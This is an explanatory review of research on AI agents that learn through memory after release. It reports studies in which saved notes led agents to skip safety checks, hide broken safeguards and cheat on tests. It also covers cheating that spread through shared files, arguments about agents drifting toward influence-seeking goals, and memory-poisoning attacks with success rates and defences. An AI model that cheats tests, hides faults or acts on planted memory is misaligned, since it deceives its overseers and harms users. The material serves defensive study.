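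The table shows how often five Claude models took an unsafe action in everyday tasks and hid a broken safeguard. The last column gives the effect of the same test-repair notes on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory → notes (%) | Hidden faults, no memory → notes (%) | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench (points) |
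|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 → 79 | 11 → 78 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 → 58 | 12 → 77 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 → 39 | 3 → 82 | 16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 → 16 | 5 → 41 | 45 |
| Fable 5 | 1 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 1 |

These effects come from lasting memory, since only the notes the agents had written carried over to the new session. Sonnet 4.6 would have appeared almost perfectly cautious in a safety test run with an empty memory.

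Newer models generally took fewer unsafe actions, but the results for cheating were less reassuring. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% of runs to 74%. Part of this rise came from the model finishing more runs, because Liang and colleagues counted unfinished runs as honest. Among finished runs, its rate rose from 60% to 95%, and even Fable 5's rose from 22% to 34%.

Liang and colleagues scripted the first sessions and chose later tasks where the lessons didn't apply, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice. Five of the six models came from Anthropic. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes than the Claude models but still took more unsafe actions with them than without them.

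### Reflection that the agent saves

An agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. The post draws on value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. The result may be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, such as a plan to end all suffering by killing everyone.

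The argument assumes that an agent will question its goals as well as its methods, and the post gives several reasons to expect this. An agent meant to be both helpful and harmless will sometimes have to decide which matters more. It will also face situations where nobody has said what they want. Developers may encourage reflection too. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. Changes in the agent's beliefs about the world could also affect its values. For example, an agent that cares about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist.

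Memory matters here because an agent can save a conclusion in one session and build on it in later ones. The agent then has to act on that conclusion even where it conflicts with the model's training.

Each step is open to doubt. An agent can think carefully about how to finish a task without asking whether the task is worth doing, and developers may manage to build agents that don't question their instructions. According to the post, several other researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger value systematization. The effects of strong character training might also persist however much the agent reflects. If the agent reasons and keeps notes in ordinary language, a monitor could spot a worrying conclusion before the agent acts on it.

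None of the experiments described here tests this argument directly. The closest result comes from Liang and colleagues, who had users say "you should prioritize speed here" before a small chore. For each Claude model, between 77% and 99% of the notes about this remark recorded it as a lasting goal, and Sonnet 4.6 then skipped safety checks in more than half of the later tasks. This shows that an agent can save a new goal and follow it in another session. But the goal came from careless note-taking, and the agents hadn't reconsidered what they valued.

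### Spread through shared memory

If one agent's goal changes, the change affects only that agent's work unless other agents can learn from it. Agents on the same project may already share an instruction file, and according to the post, future agents will probably share larger memories or even weight updates. One agent's conclusions could then reach all the others without a person passing them on.

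Mallen argues that harmful goals might spread especially well because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later agents, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task doesn't. If an agent that wants influence can write to a shared store and other agents adopt the values they read there, values that favour influence will tend to spread. The argument fails if no agent comes to want long-term influence, if agents can't write to one another's memory, or if they treat what they read as information and keep their own values.

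In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how behavior spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

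In most of the experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file listed each member's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat and those cheats were labelled as rejected, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

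Agents seem to have treated the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, and they could also see a method that worked. But responses varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

Most of these results depend on what an agent could see while it worked. The shared file carried code from one round to the next, so it was a simple kind of shared memory, but the experiments mostly don't show a lasting change in the agents. Two of them did test whether the effect outlasted the file:

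- In the first, the agent moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, with an empty file. It cheated 70% of the time if it had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it hadn't.
- In the second, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could easily explain with 168 agents in each group.

The habit therefore lasted while the old conversation was still in the context window and mostly disappeared when only notes carried over. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory could have lasting effects. In Liang and colleagues' study, the agents' notes did increase cheating in new sessions, but those agents had repaired ten tests and had often written down a general procedure. Later cheating may depend more on what an agent chooses to record than on what it has seen.

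Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so they had copied a way of solving one problem rather than adopted a new goal.

Honest agents also had some influence. When they posted warnings in the networks, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In small teams, the timing of the warning mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted.

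### Changes that people can read

The Oxford initiative distinguishes memory from changed weights. A developer can delete a stored document that contains something harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit that training has put into the weights. Restoring the old weights would remove the habit, along with everything useful the model had learned since.

The post makes a similar distinction and adds a second, between bounded updates, which keep the agent close to the version the developer tested, and unbounded ones, which let it drift arbitrarily far. It describes changes that are both unreadable and unbounded as by far the most dangerous. One disadvantage of text is that if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent can copy itself by copying those files to a new agent, without stealing any weights.

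A reviewer can read a note without recognising the danger in it. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how broad each permission note was. The notes rated narrowest still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those rated broadest. In the test-repair experiments, a note about updating outdated tests would look sensible to almost any reviewer. Safety checks therefore have to cover the agent's behaviour as well as its files.

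Bounds on how much a system may change are also hard to set. The Oxford initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a system moves more than a set distance from the version that evaluators approved. For weights, the distance could be the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers, but a small average divergence can hide a large change in a rare and dangerous situation. Limiting the size of a notes file is no better, since one sentence about never asking for confirmation changed what Sonnet 4.6 did with a payment.

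Developers could instead try to check, after each update, that the parts of a model that produce refusals are still intact. The Oxford initiative thinks this could reveal damage before it affects behaviour, and could take less work than testing every kind of request. But current methods mostly describe a model at one moment and can't yet reliably track these parts as the weights change.

When an agent stores what it learns as text, a developer can at least filter what it keeps. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave skill-writing agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then tested their saved skills on harmless tasks in a new session. Harm carried over in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. For one agent, OpenClaw, checking skills when it wrote them and again when it retrieved them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The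 filter sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that agents became safer when they had a tool for correcting their memory.

A developer who measured only performance wouldn't discover the need for such a filter. Learning made the agent better at harmless tasks in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations, and more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that evidence of useful learning is not evidence of safety.

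Memory can also make an agent safer. Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour by adding records of refused harmful requests to GPT-4o's memory. But the agent then did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. An agent can overapply the lesson "refuse requests like this one", just as it can overapply "don't ask for confirmation".

The post describes other benefits of learning after release. A developer who finds a mistake could correct the agent within days, without waiting for the next model. An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest, and monitors could read its notes as well as its current reasoning.

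For these reasons, according to the post, companies will probably not publicly offer agents whose weights can change without limit. They might use such agents internally and release tested copies. This could change if open-weight agents of that kind became widespread and performed much better than agents that learn through text.

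## False and planted memories, and safeguards on self-modification

Even an agent that learns only through text can save something false. If a web page misleads an agent, the harm usually stops when the session ends, but if the agent saves the misleading text, it can come back in later sessions, even after the page is gone. The agent then finds the text among its own notes, beside facts it established itself, with nothing to show that it came from an outside source. If several agents share the memory store, all of them can act on the false text.

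A bad entry can get into the store in different ways. An agent may draw the wrong conclusion, as Claude did about the Pokémon Center near Mt. Moon. The transcript often contains evidence against an error like this, so a later review can find it. An agent can also keep private data by mistake, such as a password that a user pasted into a conversation. This entry may be accurate, but it could surface in someone else's session. Anthropic says Claude will usually refuse to write sensitive information in its memory files, and suggests that developers add a stricter filter.

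The third possibility is memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants text for the agent to save and act on later. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context window. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful save. Planted text is also harder to find than an honest error, because the attacker can word it to look like a normal fact or company policy.

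### How often planted memories work

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, in office assistants that handled email and calendars. Each system received a simulated working week of messages, followed by emails and invitations containing planted text. The attacker couldn't open the memory store or talk to the agent directly. Across four models, the systems saved about 98% of the planted entries, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time when a user later made an ordinary request on the same subject.

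Other designs save much less. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model gpt-oss-120b. OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases and later acted on 17% of what it had saved. Hermes saved it in 67% of cases and acted on 65% of what it had saved. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes.

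Two design choices explain much of this difference. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, so it kept 65% of planted statements that looked like ordinary facts, while OpenClaw kept 8%. Hermes also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for an entry before it can act on it. Both choices make Hermes better at remembering useful lessons but also easier to poison.

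*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 1,227 cases. Without any defence, planted text changed the agent's behaviour in 62.6% of cases on average, ranging from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for the newer GPT-5. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than text from the user, which is a concern for shared memory.

These percentages don't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice, because the researchers chose the attacks and made sure a relevant request followed. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that an earlier attack inserted over 95% of its entries and succeeded 70% of the time, but only under idealised conditions. None of these studies tested a leading model from the second half of 2026. The risk isn't purely theoretical, since Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving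 Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

### Recording where an entry came from

The harness can attach a source and a date to every memory entry. If a web page later turns out to be false, a developer can find everything the agent saved from it. The agent can also give less weight to a stranger's email than to its user's instructions.

The harness should record the source of each claim, since models can't reliably tell which text in the context window a claim came from. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the audit log for its memory stores shows which agent and session produced each memory. But an agent may read fifty web pages in one session, and the log doesn't by itself identify which page a particular note came from. Compaction makes the source harder to trace by mixing several sources into one summary.

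Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study of agents that kept an outdated conclusion without a record of its source. The agents couldn't correct the conclusion, and they did worse than agents with an empty memory.

A source label doesn't show whether an entry is true. When Gao et al. only ranked retrieved entries by source reliability, planted text still succeeded in 52.4% of cases. A trusted colleague can also be mistaken, or be the attacker, as in some of the scenarios in Torres et al.

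### Treating stored text as information

A harness can also instruct the model to treat memories as information it may weigh or ignore, instead of as orders. Torres and colleagues built a stricter version in which a second model checks each retrieved entry and drops any that contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source. Combined with strict rules for saving memories, this check reduced the attacks' average success rate to below 12% for three of the models and to 20% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues report that the agents lost little of their usefulness.

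The main drawback of a screen that drops instructions is that it would also drop many good lessons, such as "Start Redis before running the API tests," which are useful because the agent follows them. Losing these notes would remove much of the benefit of learning, so the screen needs an exception for trusted sources, and that exception is only as reliable as the labels recording where each note came from.

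This safeguard also does little against false facts. An agent that treats a wrong email address purely as information will still send the message to the wrong person. Torres and colleagues tested five systems, and the least vulnerable was ExpeL, a memory system that stores past attempts as examples. Agents using it still acted on planted text in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

### Limiting what the agent can write

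Permissions can protect part of the memory completely. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its managed memory stores, explains that a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make any of them read-only. The file system rejects any write to a read-only store, whatever the model has read or decided. A company could keep its security standards in a read-only store and give each user a separate writable one, so that text planted in one user's store would not spread to the standards or to other users' stores.

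i-SCOOP, a technology site, recommends read-only access for anything an agent doesn't need to change, particularly if the agent handles untrusted text. The default is to allow writing, so a developer who doesn't think about permissions gets the riskier setting. Read-only stores have a cost too, because an agent that finds a mistake in the company's standards can't fix it and has to ask someone who can. And the writable store is still open to attack, since an agent that can save lessons can save false ones.

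### Reviewing an entry before it takes effect

Most defences that researchers have tested check an entry before the harness saves it. Prompt-injection filters are the obvious choice because they already exist, but they look for commands. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks that used recognisable commands or other conspicuous patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Another caught 52% of attacks overall but flagged 45% of harmless text. Torres and colleagues found that a filter using GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of attacks in a commanding tone but only 6% of those written as polite requests or false facts.

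Checks designed for memory do better. The table shows how often planted text changed an agent's behaviour in Gao and colleagues' tests, averaged over the ten models. Some attacks put all the harmful content in one entry. Some spread it over several entries that each looked harmless, and others used an entry that had no effect until a particular situation arose.

| Defence | One entry (%) | Several entries (%) | Dormant entry (%) | All cases (%) |
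|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Ranking by source | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Combined defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check works well when one entry contains all the harm, because the reviewer can see the problem at the time. It is much weaker against the other two kinds of attack, because the entry may not be harmful yet. Ranking by source helps mainly when the harm is spread across several entries, because the attack fails unless the agent retrieves them all together. Combining both methods with a filter for unusual entries lowered accuracy on normal tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%, but about one planted entry in nine still worked.

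In a study of agents that work with health records, Sunil and colleagues found that a badly chosen trust threshold can block every new memory entry or let subtle attacks through. A person could review the doubtful cases, but this delays learning.

### A fixed core

An agent should be unable to edit certain parts of its harness, including its permissions, the tests an edit must pass, the log of changes and the program that restores old versions. Otherwise, a single bad edit could remove the means of detecting and undoing it. Prime Agent's base prompt, which the agent can add to but not change, is a limited example of this protection.

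A rule in control code gives stronger protection than a rule in a prompt. If a company's deployment service refuses any release that hasn't passed a security scan, a false note about skipping scans might waste the agent's time, but it couldn't put unscanned code into use. However, the agent can't improve the control code, so people have to find and fix any mistakes in it. The control code also can't prevent harm from actions it permits. An assistant with permission to send email can send a confidential document to the wrong address without breaking any fixed rule.

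### Versions, expiry and deletion

Some bad entries will get past every check, so developers also need a way to remove them. In Anthropic's managed stores, every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can edit, with a record of the session that made the change. A developer can list and compare the versions and see what the memory contained on a given day.

Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days after the change, and keeps the most recent versions of an existing memory for longer. Developers who need a longer history can export the other versions. There is no command to restore an old version, so the developer retrieves the old text and saves it as a new change. The mistake and its correction both stay in the record.

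This version history is useful for fixing mistakes but can retain private data. If an agent saves a customer's password and the developer deletes the memory, the old versions still contain the password. Anthropic therefore provides a "redact" command, which removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who changed what and when. The command doesn't work on the current version of a memory, so the developer has to replace or delete the memory first. Copies in other notes or exported files have to be removed separately.

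Expiry dates can limit how long an undiscovered error lasts. If an agent had to reconfirm every deployment rule after 14 days, a false rule would then expire unless something appeared to confirm it. But the agent would spend time rechecking correct rules, and could lose one that was rarely used but important. It might also confirm the false rule using another note it had based on that rule.

### A false rule, from day 3 to day 20

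Suppose a company starts using an agent to release its software, with a managed memory store that other teams' agents can read. The following happens:

- On day 1, the agent creates a file of deployment rules, all of them correct.
- On day 3, it reads a supplier's guide and adds a false rule that releases to the billing service can skip the security scan.
- On day 6, it writes a skill for billing releases that leaves out the scan.
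- On day 8, it adds two correct rules to the deployment file.
- On day 10, a dreaming run merges the notes into a new store, and the developer switches all sessions to it.
- On day 14, another team's agent copies the false rule into its own store.
- By day 20, the first agent has made nine billing releases without a scan, and one of them has exposed customers' records. An engineer then discovers the rule.

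The version from day 1 is 19 days old, so it is still available. Restoring it would remove the false rule from the original file, but also the two correct rules from day 8. It would not change the agent's behaviour, because sessions have been using the new store since day 10. Each store keeps only the versions written in it, so the new store's history starts with the false rule already in place.

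Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original store after such a switch. Deleting it also deletes its versions, so the developer would have to reconstruct the change on day 3 from that session's transcript, if it still exists. Archiving is much safer because it makes the store read-only, at least until the developer trusts the new store.

To repair the damage, the developer has to trace the rule in both directions:

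| What to trace | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's guide | Transcript of the day 3 session | Check everything else the agent saved from it |
| The release skill | Sessions that read the rule and then wrote something | Put the scan back and test the skill |
| The page in the new store | Output of the dreaming run | Remove the false rule and keep the correct ones |
| The other team's copy | Sessions of other agents that read the store | Correct it and trace its effects too |
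| The nine releases | Deployment logs | Scan each one and withdraw any that are unsafe |
| The exposed records | Access logs | Secure the data and inform the customers |

Anthropic's event log helps with this because it records an agent's reads as well as its writes. But if every session loaded the deployment file, everything the agent wrote after day 3 is suspect. The developer still needs a way to find out which notes affected the agent's behaviour.

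Gao and colleagues do this by removing entries and running the same request again. If r is the response with all the retrieved entries and r₋ᵢ the response without entry i, the entry's influence is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

where d measures how different the responses are. In the example, let d be 1 if the agent goes from skipping the scan to running it, and 0 if nothing changes. Removing the rule alone has no effect, because the skill still leaves out the scan. Removing the skill alone has no effect either, because the agent still reads the rule. Both entries have an influence of 0, and a developer who tested them separately would clear them both.

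Removing two entries together reveals the problem. Gao and colleagues compare the effects with

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

Here the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which shows that either entry can do the harm alone. If an attack needed both entries, removing either would stop it, and the result would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the study, removing the planted entries corrected 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses, depending on the type of attack, but the researchers knew which entries to remove.

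Current memory systems seldom update related notes when one is corrected. Ding and colleagues cite two tests of whether a change to one memory also updated the entries that depended on it. The systems scored 3% and 1%. Editing memory also cannot scan the nine releases or make leaked records private again. Those releases may even have left misleading evidence, such as a note that billing releases have gone smoothly without scans. That note could lead the agent to adopt the same rule again after the developer deletes it.

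### More work on remembering than on repair

Researchers have paid much less attention to this kind of repair than to building up memory. In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues recorded which stages of memory each of 435 works dealt with, and a work could count towards several.

| Stage | Works | Share of the 435 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62 |
| Writing | 200 | 46 |
| Auditing | 88 | 20 |
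| Forgetting | 66 | 15 |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6 |

None of the works reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. Only 72 of them addressed authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action.

The survey doesn't cover the whole field, and one person assigned most of the labels. But Ding and colleagues specifically searched for work on governance and rollback, including in neighbouring fields such as databases, which should have made the gap look smaller than it is. The gap is narrowing. The share of works that dealt with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although rollback alone stayed below 10%.

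Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that combined real actions, a privacy limit and recovery from a bad memory. A memory system can therefore score very well on existing benchmarks without evidence that it could be cleaned up after an attack.

### When to test again

Safety tests can catch a harmful change that nobody recognised as harmful from its text. It makes more sense to run them immediately after any change that affects security, money or what the agent can do without asking, and after a set number of other changes. If a developer ran them only after every 100 changed entries, for example, the single line added on day 3 would probably not have triggered a test.

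Dormant entries are hard to catch this way. If an entry affects one task in 200, a test of 50 random tasks has a 22% chance of including one where it matters (1 − 0.995^50). A 95% chance would take about 600 tasks. Targeted tests need far fewer tasks. One simulated billing release on day 3 would probably have exposed the false rule. But someone has to think of the test beforehand, and no fixed set of tests will cover every rule an agent might invent.

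### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also defines when a changed system needs a new assessment. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

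When a system keeps learning after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification under the Act if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system's later inputs, which could happen if an agent saved its own mistaken judgements as lessons.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a retailer's system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, with new kinds of data and analysis of video recordings, this is likely to be a substantial modification. Two other changes are less clear cases. One is regular retraining on recent applications, even if the system's accuracy shifts between groups of people. The other is changing the scoring weights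 through the vendor's own settings, which can alter the risks without changing any code or training data. An agent that saves a new lesson about what makes a good applicant could alter the risks in much the same way.

A provider could therefore try to describe its plan for learning so broadly in the first assessment that almost nothing counts as unforeseen. It could describe how an agent saves and checks its lessons, but it could hardly list every lesson in advance, and a planted lesson would be especially hard to present as a planned change. It isn't yet clear how regulators would treat such a case. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

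Even a planned change to one system can make another perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system that estimates the risks of surgery receives an update that its provider declared in advance. The update makes that system more accurate, but a second system that uses its risk scores to decide when to raise an alarm may now perform worse. Patients face a different risk, although neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Agents that share a memory store could affect one another in the same way.

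The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were running late. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

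Many agents will fall outside these rules because general-purpose assistants and coding agents aren't automatically high-risk. These systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with. A company that deliberately turns one into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Schnurr points out that the Act is less suited to an agent that drifts into high-risk work through its own decisions, since nobody chose that purpose for it.
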